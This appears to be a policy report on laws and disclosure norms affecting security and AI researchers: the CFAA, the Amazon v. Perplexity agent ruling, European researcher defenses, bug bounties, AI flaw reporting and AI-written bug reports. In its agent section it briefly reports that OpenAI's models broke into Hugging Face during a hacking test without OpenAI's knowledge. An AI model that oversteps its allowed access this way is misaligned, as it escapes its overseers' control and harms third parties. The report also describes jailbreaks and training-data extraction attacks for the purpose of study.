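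The leading case that bears on opening a second account after a ban is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that collected its users' messages and contacts from several social networks. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses, but Power kept accessing the site with its users' permission. The Ninth Circuit held that Power's access after the letter was without authorization, although breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough on its own.

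Federal prosecutors take a similar view of "unambiguous written cease and desist communications" that a person has received and understood. An automated notice that an account is suspended might not qualify, since it could mean only that the account is closed. A lawyer's letter telling the researcher never to use the service again probably would. She could reply that she is still authorized because the company lets in anyone with an email address, and the company would say that it had revoked her authorization. The Copyright Office's view that a second account isn't circumvention doesn't settle this, because authorization under the CFAA is a separate question.

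As an example of a case it would bring, the Justice Department describes someone who is allowed to use only her own account on a shared service but gets into another user's. A researcher who gets another user's data by persuading a chatbot to fetch it, instead of by guessing a password, would probably be treated the same way.

Careful testers avoid putting strangers' data at risk by creating two accounts and checking whether one can read the other's messages. If a chatbot shows a researcher a stranger's messages when she wasn't trying to get them, she has not accessed them intentionally, but her legal position gets worse if she then tries to get more. Personal details that a model memorized during training are a harder case because they don't belong to any user's account.

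Some chatbots can run code or operate other programs on the company's machines. Running code in the space set aside for users is ordinary use. Getting out of that space and into the company's internal systems is what Congress had in mind when it wrote the CFAA, even if the way in was a chatbot. A researcher who plans to test for this should want permission in advance, usually through a bug bounty whose scope includes those systems. Without it, she would depend on prosecutors accepting her good faith and on the company choosing not to sue.

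The policy most clearly protects the last two acts if she is looking for a security flaw, even though they are the most intrusive. The instruction on good-faith research may not cover a researcher who opens a second account to finish a study of racial bias, though she does far less to the company's computers.

### When an AI agent does the work

Testers increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The first federal appeals ruling on how the CFAA applies to agents came in August 2026, in a dispute about shopping.

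Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can find and buy items on Amazon through a customer's account when the customer asks. Amazon had sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block the agent. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using the agent on Amazon's systems. Jones Day (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures* because Amazon had withdrawn its permission, even though the customers had given theirs.

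On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. According to the law firm WSGR, the court reasoned that Perplexity doesn't "access" Amazon's servers because Perplexity's servers never connect to them. The browser on the customer's computer exchanges data with Amazon and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to do next. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person," and concluded that the customer is the one accessing Amazon's servers.

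The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to prosecution.

Researchers had seen that the case could affect them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech and also filed a brief, called the ruling a win for independent journalism and research. The ruling should also help people who build testing tools. EFF reports that the CFAA often comes up when it advises developers, including those who only make tools for others to use.

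The person who runs the tool gains much less, because she is now clearly the one accessing the computer. *Policy Pulse* points out that using the tool does not resolve any problems with her authorization. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide the question of authorization, so *Power Ventures* remains a risk for anyone who has received a cease-and-desist letter. The court also considered only the way Comet works, so a testing service that connects to a chatbot from its own servers might get a different result.

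The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms. In a comment posted below McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman wrote that ruling in Perplexity's favor raises the question of its users' own legal position. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit for a rehearing, according to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. The case went back to the district court.

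The ruling assumes that a user told the agent what to do. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Policy Pulse* reported that OpenAI had not known what the models were doing. The CFAA punishes intentional access, and it is hard to say who intended the break-in. When someone at Bailey's talk asked about agents that drift from their instructions, he replied that there was still a prompt somewhere, and that people can become accountable if they keep running a model after learning how it behaves. By that reasoning, a researcher whose agent gets into a stranger's account can probably claim not to have expected it the first time, but not if they keep running the agent and it happens again.

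### Civil suits, state laws and trade secrets

The charging policy does not affect private suits, as a 2022 note on the legal news site JD Supra warned researchers. *Van Buren* gives researchers some help in those suits, because the Court observed that the CFAA's definition of loss focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A company whose real complaint is bad publicity may have trouble showing such harm.

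That point has already helped a research group. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the center had broken X's terms by scraping posts and violated the CFAA by using someone else's login to an analytics service. A district judge dismissed the suit in March 2024. He found that X had not alleged the kind of loss the CFAA requires. X appealed, and the center had to pay for lawyers in the meantime.

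Every state also has a computer crime law, and state prosecutors don't answer to the Justice Department. In 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found that a Missouri state website was exposing teachers' Social Security numbers in code that any browser can display. The newspaper told the state and held the story until the site was fixed. Governor Mike Parson called Renaud a hacker and demanded a criminal investigation. The county prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022, but federal policy could not have required him to decline. Some state laws are also broader than the CFAA. McCarthy describes California's as one of them, although Amazon's claim under it failed along with the federal one.

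Trade-secret and contract claims can succeed even when nobody has hacked anything. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology published research on a flaw in the startup code of some older iPhone chips, which Apple can't fix with a software update. Magnet Forensics, which makes tools for examining phones, sued on July 7. It alleged that the research came from a confidential Magnet technique that Mario Del Gaudio had learned while working there as a contractor. Paradigm Shift says its work was independent.

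Judge Victoria Marie Calvert of the federal court in northern Georgia found that Magnet was likely to succeed on its trade-secret and contract claims. *Policy Pulse* reported that she ordered the defendants to take down the article, the code and the technical explanation by the end of July 23, by which time they had been public for five weeks. The newsletter observed that the Justice Department's policy and companies' safe harbor promises would have made no difference, because they all deal with anti-hacking laws.

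The order was preliminary, and it depended on an alleged former contractor's duties to a company. Someone who has only used a public product is in a better position, because federal trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper. AI testers who accept confidential early access to a model are closer to Del Gaudio's situation. If they later find the same flaw in the public version, they may have to prove they didn't learn of it under the agreement.

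## Legal defenses for researchers in other countries

Researchers in the United States rely on a policy about when prosecutors should bring charges, which they cannot enforce in court. Belgium and Portugal protect researchers by statute, Latvia has drafted a legal permission, and Britain has debated a legal defense for years. The four approaches differ on who should be protected and what researchers must do to keep that protection, but all were designed for people looking for security flaws.

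### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

In the mid-1980s, hackers and a technology journalist broke into Prestel, British Telecom's online information service. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, traced the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* to this incident in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024). Section 1 of the Act makes it a crime to use a computer to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

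The Act has no public-interest defense. A researcher who admits that she had no permission has admitted most of the offense, however good her reasons. She must rely instead on the discretion of prosecutors, who consider whether a case is in the public interest. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. This protection is weaker than the American charging policy, since no published rule commits prosecutors to declining the case.

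The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition backed by security companies, has pressed for a statutory defense since about 2020. It proposes that courts consider harm versus benefit, proportionality, intent and competence, according to *Policy Pulse*. In a briefing published by the UK Parliament, the campaign asks for a defense against "unjust civil litigation" as well as prosecution, which is more than the American policy offers. Draft wording in other written evidence to Parliament would have made the accused prove that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest.

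Successive British governments have endorsed a public-interest defense without enacting one. In 2023 Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended such a defense, and the chancellor promised to carry out all his recommendations. By January 2025 Vallance was a minister in the House of Lords. When Lord Holmes of Richmond proposed a defense there, Vallance asked him to withdraw it, and Holmes did, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign responds to withdrawal of amendment to update Computer Misuse Act*.

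Peers tried again with the Crime and Policing Bill. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Cameron of Lochiel says the Conservatives support the amendment's intentions. Another speaker in the same debate warns against a "perverse incentive" that would let people with "malevolent intent" escape conviction. This is the main objection to any defense, because a criminal caught inside someone's network can always claim to have been doing research.

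Campaigners reply that other countries protect researchers and have not reported trouble convicting criminals. This evidence is limited because several of those protections are only a few years old and the American one is not a statute. Putting the burden of proof on the accused answers the objection better, because an intruder who had kept no notes, sent the owner no report and saved a folder of stolen records would find it hard to prove that he had acted in the public interest.

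### A defense for about 300 people

In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would create a statutory defense for researchers who met "certain safeguards." The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, included the reform as part of a National Security Bill. A week later The Record reported the safeguards, relying on people whom officials had briefed:

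- The defense would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems.
- The researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability.
- She would have to be a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which grants chartered status to security professionals.
- She would have to do the testing herself and could not direct anyone else to do it.

Officials said about 300 people held the accreditation. *Policy Pulse* compares that with 69,600 people in the profession, a share of 0.4 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the 69,600 never test strangers' computers, and more people might seek accreditation if it brought legal protection. But the larger figure also leaves out hobbyists and many academics, who do and would have the most trouble qualifying. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said such a rule would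 "criminalise the individual, not the act."

The limits on conduct may do more harm than the limit on who can use the defense. Owners often refuse to act on a report without proof that the flaw is real, and researchers can't provide that proof if they have to stop at the first sign of a flaw. Commercial services outside Britain already scan the whole internet continuously, so the defense would permit the work that British researchers least need to do themselves. The requirement to do the testing personally is also awkward for anyone who uses AI agents, and The Record found that the proposal did not address such agents.

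The Home Office answered that it was still refining the proposal and had to balance research against national security, so the version that reaches Parliament may give researchers more protection.

### Amendment 164

Supporters have also tried to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services but has no defense for researchers. In February 2026, members of a House of Commons committee proposed two reviews of the Computer Misuse Act. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records one sponsor telling the committee that he wished "to seek a vote." Both sponsors withdrew their clauses after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*.

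Amendment 164 revived the request in the House of Lords. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) gives its text and lists sponsors from the Liberal Democrats, the Conservatives and the independent crossbenches. The amendment would give the government twelve months to publish a review of whether a defense to the section 1 offense is "necessary or desirable" for the security of essential services. The review would have to consider good-faith researchers, the safeguards a defense should contain and other countries' approaches. The government would then tell Parliament whether it intended to propose anything. The amendment would not itself create a defense, though news coverage has sometimes treated it as a reform of the Act.

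The Lords committee sat on September 1 and 3 without reaching the amendment. *Policy Pulse* noted that another sitting was due on September 9 and that the sponsors could try again at the bill's next stage. It is unclear what happened to the amendment after that. On October 19, the government proposed amending the bill to address AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

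### Latvia's draft permission

On July 29, 2026, Latvia's Ministry of Defence published a draft in which a proposed Article 39(1) of the National Cyber Security Law would give researchers permission to probe certain systems, so they would not need a defense for having done it. According to *Policy Pulse*, anyone could use the permission without accreditation, and it would cover the systems of organizations the law already regulates, namely providers of essential and important services and operators of critical computing infrastructure.

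A researcher could access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery." Her actions would have to be necessary to identify, verify and report the flaw, and they could not disproportionately burden the system or endanger its security, data or continued operation. An organization that received a report would have to notify the national cyber authority and fix the flaw. No American protection stops organizations from using the terms of their own disclosure programs to narrow researchers' rights, but this one would, according to the ministry's explanatory note.

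*Policy Pulse* objects that the draft bases protection on outcomes rather than intent. The ministry's note refers repeatedly to good faith, but the article itself never mentions the researcher's intent. If she sends a normally harmless request to an old hospital server and it crashes, her care and motives would not clearly count, because the article's test is what happened to the system. The note adds that the researcher bears responsibility and must hold back unless she is certain that an action is safe, which nobody testing an unfamiliar system can be.

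The criticism is mostly right, though a court might read the draft more leniently. To "endanger" a system means to expose it to risk, so a researcher whose test made a server fail could still argue that she followed the rule because she took a sensible precaution. Rules based on conduct also have the advantage that server logs can show how many records she opened, while a dispute about intent may lead police to read her private messages. *Policy Pulse* suggests adding intent to the article and presuming a violation when harm occurs, a presumption the researcher could rebut.

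A second weakness is that the draft does not amend Latvia's Criminal Law. According to the note, research within the rules would not be the "arbitrary access" that the Criminal Law punishes, but the note does not bind prosecutors or judges. On June 29, a month before the draft appeared, police opened criminal proceedings against the security expert Elvis Strazdiņš after he publicly analyzed a breach at the state forestry company. Public comments on the draft closed on August 28.

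### What Belgium and Portugal enacted

Belgium adopted its legal protection for security researchers in a whistleblower law of November 28, 2022, which took effect in February 2023. A law of April 26, 2024, which implements NIS2, the European Union's directive on the security of essential services, revised the protection. Anyone may use it, even without the system owner's consent to the test. A person who meets the conditions commits no offense under the main hacking provisions for acts that were necessary to report the flaw.

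To qualify for Belgium's legal defense, a researcher must act without fraudulent purpose or intent to harm, and do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw. Within 24 hours of discovering a possible vulnerability, she must send a short notice to the organization responsible and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority. A full report must follow within 72 hours of the discovery. She may not publish without the Centre's consent. She also needs a written agreement before testing the systems of some sensitive bodies, such as the intelligence services and the courts.

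Portugal amended its cybercrime law by decree in December 2025, also as part of implementing NIS2. The new Article 8-A exempts illegal access and illegal interception from punishment when they serve the public interest in cybersecurity. The researcher's only aims must be to find vulnerabilities she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may earn her normal professional pay but may not seek any other economic advantage, which leaves some doubt about whether she may accept bounties.

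The Portuguese law is more specific about methods than the Belgian one. It prohibits overloading a service, phishing and other deception, stealing passwords, installing malware, and deleting or altering data. The researcher must immediately report any vulnerability to the system's owner, the national cybersecurity center, and whoever is responsible for any personal data involved. She must keep the information she obtained confidential and delete it within ten days after the vulnerability is fixed.

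German computer scientists seem unsure that their country has solved the problem, though it often appears in lists of countries said to have done so, including CyberUp's. In August 2026, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from the German Informatics Society, still proposed changes to the criminal law to protect people who report flaws (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026).

### How the designs compare

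| Law or proposal | Who qualifies | Does intent matter? | Must she report? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government proposal, as reported | Accredited British nationals | Not specified in reports | Not specified in reports | Defense in court |
| CyberUp's proposed defense | Anyone who can show competence | Yes | Not one of the four tests | Defense in court |
| Latvia's draft | Anyone | Not in the article itself | Reporting must be part of the purpose | Permission, with the criminal law unchanged |
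| Belgium | Anyone | Yes | Yes, within 24 and 72 hours | No offense |
| Portugal | Anyone | Yes | Yes, immediately | Not punishable |

Accreditation lets police quickly tell who is protected, but it is weak evidence that a particular test was careful. An accredited consultant could copy a customer database to find a flaw that a student could find by reading two records from accounts she made herself. Belgium and Portugal instead base protection on how the test was done. That seems the better rule, especially since governments have had no easy way to accredit people who work under pseudonyms or in their spare time.

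Mandatory reporting gives an honest researcher good evidence of her intentions, but in Belgium it also requires her to give up the threat of publication that pushed vendors to fix their products in the 1990s. She must trust the Centre to let her publish if the vendor does nothing, and she must trust whoever reads her report. In July 2026, Germany's interior ministry drafted a bill that, according to press accounts, would have the defensive cybersecurity agency pass vulnerabilities to the country's foreign intelligence service. *Policy Pulse* warned that researchers might stop reporting to the agency. Researchers with a legal duty to report could stop only by giving up their legal protection.

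The difference between a defense and an immunity matters most before trial. If the law provides only a defense, prosecutors can charge a researcher and leave her to argue it in court, perhaps a year after police took her computers. In Belgium, a researcher who met the conditions has committed no crime, so a prosecutor who agrees that she met them has nothing to charge. The difference is smaller in practice, because British prosecutors are supposed to consider likely defenses before they charge anyone, and Belgian police can still investigate whether a researcher followed the rules.

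### Whether these laws reach AI testing

NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a technology product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. Under this definition, as under CERT/CC's, a chatbot has a vulnerability if it leaks another customer's messages but not if it gives women worse career advice. The Belgian and Portuguese protections therefore cover someone testing an AI system for security flaws, but probably not someone studying bias, false statements or copied text.

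Even for security flaws, the conditions are poorly suited to AI testing. A researcher who runs thousands of prompts overnight may find hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, each of which must be reported within 24 hours in Belgium. Portugal's ban on deception presumably concerns people, but many jailbreaks work by telling the model a false story, and a cautious lawyer might worry that the ban covers them too.

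Latvia's draft also focuses on vulnerabilities, and it covers only regulated organizations. It might cover a bank's customer service chatbot but not the company that built the underlying model. It is similarly unclear which systems the British bill covers. In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's term "relevant digital service" includes large language models and chatbots.

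The British government's proposed defense would not help with either kind of AI research, because it covers only scanning, which does not include talking to a chatbot. CyberUp's version could cover a researcher who breaks into an AI company's systems to expose a danger. Its public-interest wording might also cover research on discrimination, although the campaign has argued for it on behalf of cybersecurity professionals.

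A researcher who studies only a model's answers may not need any of these defenses, because she may not be committing a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act criminalizes unauthorized access, and she has an account. But her position is less certain than it would be under *Van Buren*, because authorization under the Act depends on whether the owner consented to access "of the kind in question." An AI company could argue that it consented to ordinary prompts but not to jailbreaks.

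National laws also offer limited protection across borders. A researcher in Brussels who tests a model on servers in California may satisfy every Belgian condition and still face an American lawsuit. And since the Belgian and Portuguese provisions deal with criminal offenses, the company could close her account even if her testing was legal in both countries.

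## How vulnerability disclosure works, and how it is being adapted to AI

A researcher who finds a flaw must decide whom to tell and when to publish. No American statute governs these decisions for most researchers. They follow a custom that hackers and software companies agreed on after years of argument, and that governments have since written into their own rules. The custom fits AI less well because it developed around flaws that a vendor can reproduce, repair and announce.

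### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the 1990s most software companies preferred to keep flaws secret, while hackers practiced full disclosure. The companies argued that publishing a flaw before a fix existed helped attackers, especially if the flaw was hard to repair. The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes after the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

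The wait before publishing a flaw needs a limit, or a vendor could keep a researcher quiet forever by promising a fix. In 2000 CERT/CC began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had repaired them, with exceptions for unusual cases. Project Zero, a team Google founded in 2014 to look for flaws in any company's products, allows 90 days. If the vendor ships a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that customers have time to install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days. Hardware takes longer to repair, and a course at MIT teaches a range of 90 to more than 180 days.

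In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier repeats a point he first made in 2007, that private reporting is a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat." Vendors used to call private reporting "responsible disclosure," which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. Microsoft switched to the term "coordinated disclosure" in 2010.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then turned the custom into two standards. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing the fix. Both are voluntary, but security managers could cite them to a skeptical legal department.

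Some companies also began to pay people who reported flaws. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, and Google and Facebook had bug bounties by 2011. In 2016 the Defense Department ran Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty. More than 1,400 people registered to test a few public websites. They found 138 valid flaws, for which the department paid about $75,000. That November it opened a standing vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP), which offered no money but let anyone test for flaws and report them.

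### What governments now expect

In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, ordered civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies (VDPs) within 180 days, according to ITPro's *CISA launches security bug reporting program*. A policy could start with a single system, but within two years of the order it had to cover every system the agency had on the internet. Agencies also had to accept anonymous reports.

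CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (July 2026) gives private companies similar advice. The National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain co-wrote it. It advises companies to set the widest scope they can, acknowledge reports within a few business days and avoid silent fixes, which the vendor never mentions in its release notes. It also says that participation should not depend on a researcher's nationality. Two months before Britain's cybersecurity agency co-published this advice, the press had reported the British government's plan to protect only accredited British nationals.

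The agencies set no standard embargo length, leaving it to each company's policy and to negotiation. They warn that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw themselves. Companies face no penalty for ignoring this guidance.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a binding 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software products, has required manufacturers since September 11, 2026 to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team. *Policy Pulse* notes that the duty covers products already on the market, and that the reporting site opened with only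 a web form and no way to file voluntary reports.

Unlike Belgium's 24-hour rule for researchers, this duty falls on manufacturers. It doesn't apply to a flaw that a researcher has found but no attacker has used. From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy. The act addresses researchers' own legal risk only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage that urges member states to address researchers' possible criminal liability. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a disclose.io document, lists four member states that have legislated on this: Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal. The act may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, because it regulates products and the remote services those products need.

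### What a safe-harbor clause promises

CISA published a short model policy, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, with its 2020 order. The 2026 guidance reuses the template's central clause almost word for word.

Under the first part of the clause, if the researcher makes "a good faith effort to comply" with the policy, the agency will consider her research "to be authorized." This is stronger than a promise not to sue. Both of the CFAA's access offenses depend on whether access was authorized, so this wording weakens a prosecutor's case as well as the agency's own. Because the clause requires only a good faith effort, she shouldn't lose the protection over an honest mistake.

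The agency then promises that it "will not recommend or pursue legal action," which rules out both suing and asking prosecutors to take the case. The template doesn't mention copyright law or terms of service. In disclose.io's model text for companies, the company agrees not to bring a copyright claim for circumvention and waives any term of service that would interfere with the research. The terms-of-service waiver matters a great deal to anyone who tests through an account, because without it the terms may still forbid testing that the disclosure policy permits.

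If a third party sues a researcher, the agency promises only to "make this authorization known." That could help her in court, but it doesn't stop a cloud provider or a customer from suing.

The scope section lists the systems that researchers may test. An agency can't authorize attacks on computers that belong to someone else, so CISA tells agencies to get their vendors' permission or leave those systems out. A bank whose chatbot runs on an AI company's model has the same problem, because only the AI company can give permission to attack the model.

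The template ends with conditions for the researcher, who must report promptly, avoid disrupting the service or violating anyone's privacy, and allow a reasonable time for repairs before publishing. She may exploit the flaw only as far as needed to confirm it, and must stop once she has confirmed it or found sensitive data. The template bans phishing and tests that overload a system. It also excludes people who send "a high volume of low-quality reports," a condition that has become more important since people started using AI to write reports.

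The clause does not require the organization to keep the researcher's account open. The organization can also change the policy, though it would struggle to argue that research it had publicly authorized at the time was unauthorized.

### When a bounty buys silence

Some companies accept vulnerability reports only through a bounty platform, and only from people who agree to keep them confidential. In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a talk at a security conference, Albert (2025) argued that such terms break the bargain behind coordinated disclosure because they can forbid researchers from ever sharing what they found. A researcher under such a ban can't use the threat of publication to pressure a company that rejects her report as out of scope, or accepts it and never fixes the flaw.

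A company could fairly defend publication restrictions in its bounty program by saying that researchers don't have to take its money, but only if it also runs an ordinary VDP, where they can give up the payment and keep the right to publish. Albert said the restrictions are not always enforceable and called on platforms to ban them. In their 2026 guidance, the agencies take a similar position, advising against blanket non-disclosure agreements and telling companies to check that an outside bounty program doesn't impose one.

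### An AI flaw from discovery to repair

In July 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that a simple but odd prompt made ChatGPT recite passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. OpenAI blocked the prompt, but the researchers pointed out that this didn't fix the underlying problem, because the model had still memorized the text.

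Software's disclosure practices worked adequately in that case because the flaw was an obvious leak of personal data, the researchers demonstrated it in one company's product, and they knew how security researchers report flaws. Most AI flaws are harder to handle.

The first difficulty is agreeing on what counts as a reportable flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This covers biased career advice as well as leaked messages, but people can disagree about implicit policies, which are whatever they think the company should have promised. Companies use narrower definitions. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them in its vulnerability program and sends complaints about content elsewhere.

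The company then has to reproduce the flaw. Many software flaws can be triggered every time, but a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer on one try and a refusal on the next. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 3 percent of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 74 percent chance of never seeing one, and would need 99 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A claim of bias always needs more than one answer as evidence. The company may also have changed the model since the report without telling anyone.

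AI testers therefore need to repeat their tests, but the 2026 guidance includes "repeatedly accessing the system" among its examples of conduct that a company may prohibit. The organizers of a 2024 red-teaming event at DEF CON tried a better approach by giving participants a statement of what the model was for, requiring statistical evidence in each report, and having an independent panel settle disputes.

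A single flaw may affect several companies' models. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attack text developed on openly available models also worked on commercial chatbots from different developers. Someone who finds such a flaw must report it to each company separately, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Publishing the flaw as soon as the first company has a fix exposes the other companies' users.

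Finally, a flaw in an AI model may have no patch. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code. An AI company can block a prompt, add a filter or train the model further, but variants of the attack may still work, and the model may start refusing harmless requests, as Fable 5 did after Anthropic added its new filter. AI companies have an advantage over software vendors in that a change on their own servers reaches every user at once, but it doesn't reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A 90-day deadline assumes that the vendor can fix the flaw. If the company can only make the flaw rarer, it has to agree with the researcher on how rare is good enough, and there is no standard for deciding that.

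### Proposals for a reporting system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes adapting the institutions of software vulnerability disclosure to AI and broadening them. Researchers would file standardized reports and follow shared rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programs covering every kind of flaw, with safe harbors for the people who use them. A central body would send each report to all the companies it concerned. According to Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, the paper also recommends that governments, when buying AI, favor systems that outsiders have evaluated.

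Several of the same people then built part of this. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Many AI researchers did not know the companies' reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms differed so much that filling in one was little help with the next.

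| Form | What it accepts | Required questions | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI program | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | All incidents | 15 | 53 |
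| FLARE-AI | Any flaw | 6 | 17–30 |

Longer forms give the company more information, but people abandon them. In FLARE-AI, the reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the system stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Few of the other systems gave any guidance on handling such material.

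The finished report comes in a format that other organizations' software can read. The reporter can keep it, or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and flaw databases. FLARE-AI stores no copy by default. Several organizations, including CERT/CC, have committed to receiving reports this way.

The design handles the problem of shared flaws well. It is not known whether it leads to more or faster repairs, because Longpre and colleagues have tested it with researchers who refiled flaws they had already found, but have not measured its effect on real reporting. Sending one report to many recipients also makes secrecy harder to maintain, since, according to the 2026 guidance, an embargo is more likely to leak when more people know about it. Competing AI companies also have less practice at keeping each other's secrets than software vendors do. A better form does not protect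 the person who fills it in, and Longpre and colleagues concede that questions of liability remain.

They call AI flaw reporting "decades behind" its software equivalent. That is a fair description of the institutions, but software disclosure is also in trouble, partly because reporting has become so easy.

### Too many reports

The problem of AI-written vulnerability reports is best documented at curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, leads the small team that maintains it. During 2025, people hoping for bounties sent the team a stream of plausible but false chatbot-written reports. LWN reported that Stenberg made submitters declare whether they had used AI, and banned and publicly shamed offenders, but none of this worked for long. The project stopped paying bounties at the start of February 2026.

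The false reports then almost disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that the team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, the same share as before the AI boom. Ending the bounty may have deterred opportunists. Better models surely helped too, since maintainers of dozens of other projects described the same change.

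In his weekly email of May 18, Stenberg compared the 18 reports received on one day that month with two months' worth in 2024. By October, about ten arrived each day during some stretches. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports received over the previous few months involved AI, and that most were accurate. He can't ignore them, because the flaws are real and his users would be harmed if he did.

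The figures from November show where the work now lies. Anthropic runs a service that scans open-source programs, and curl's maintainers had signed up for it. On November 5 it sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorted them as follows:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

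Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, but only 5 needed a security advisory. In a similar case earlier, one of five flaws reported by Anthropic's Mythos was confirmed, and *Policy Pulse* concluded that 80 percent of such reports are invalid. Five is a tiny sample, and "invalid" is the wrong word for a real bug labeled as more serious than it is. Mislabeled reports still take up maintainers' time, because someone has to study each one before correcting the label.

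Since October 26, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public from the start. Stenberg admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but says his team can't cope alone and outsiders can help assess the flaws. More than 90 percent of recent submissions fell below high severity, so for most of its flaws curl has returned to something like full disclosure. The old objection to that practice has also weakened, because keeping a flaw secret protects users less when anyone with a good AI model can find it in an afternoon.

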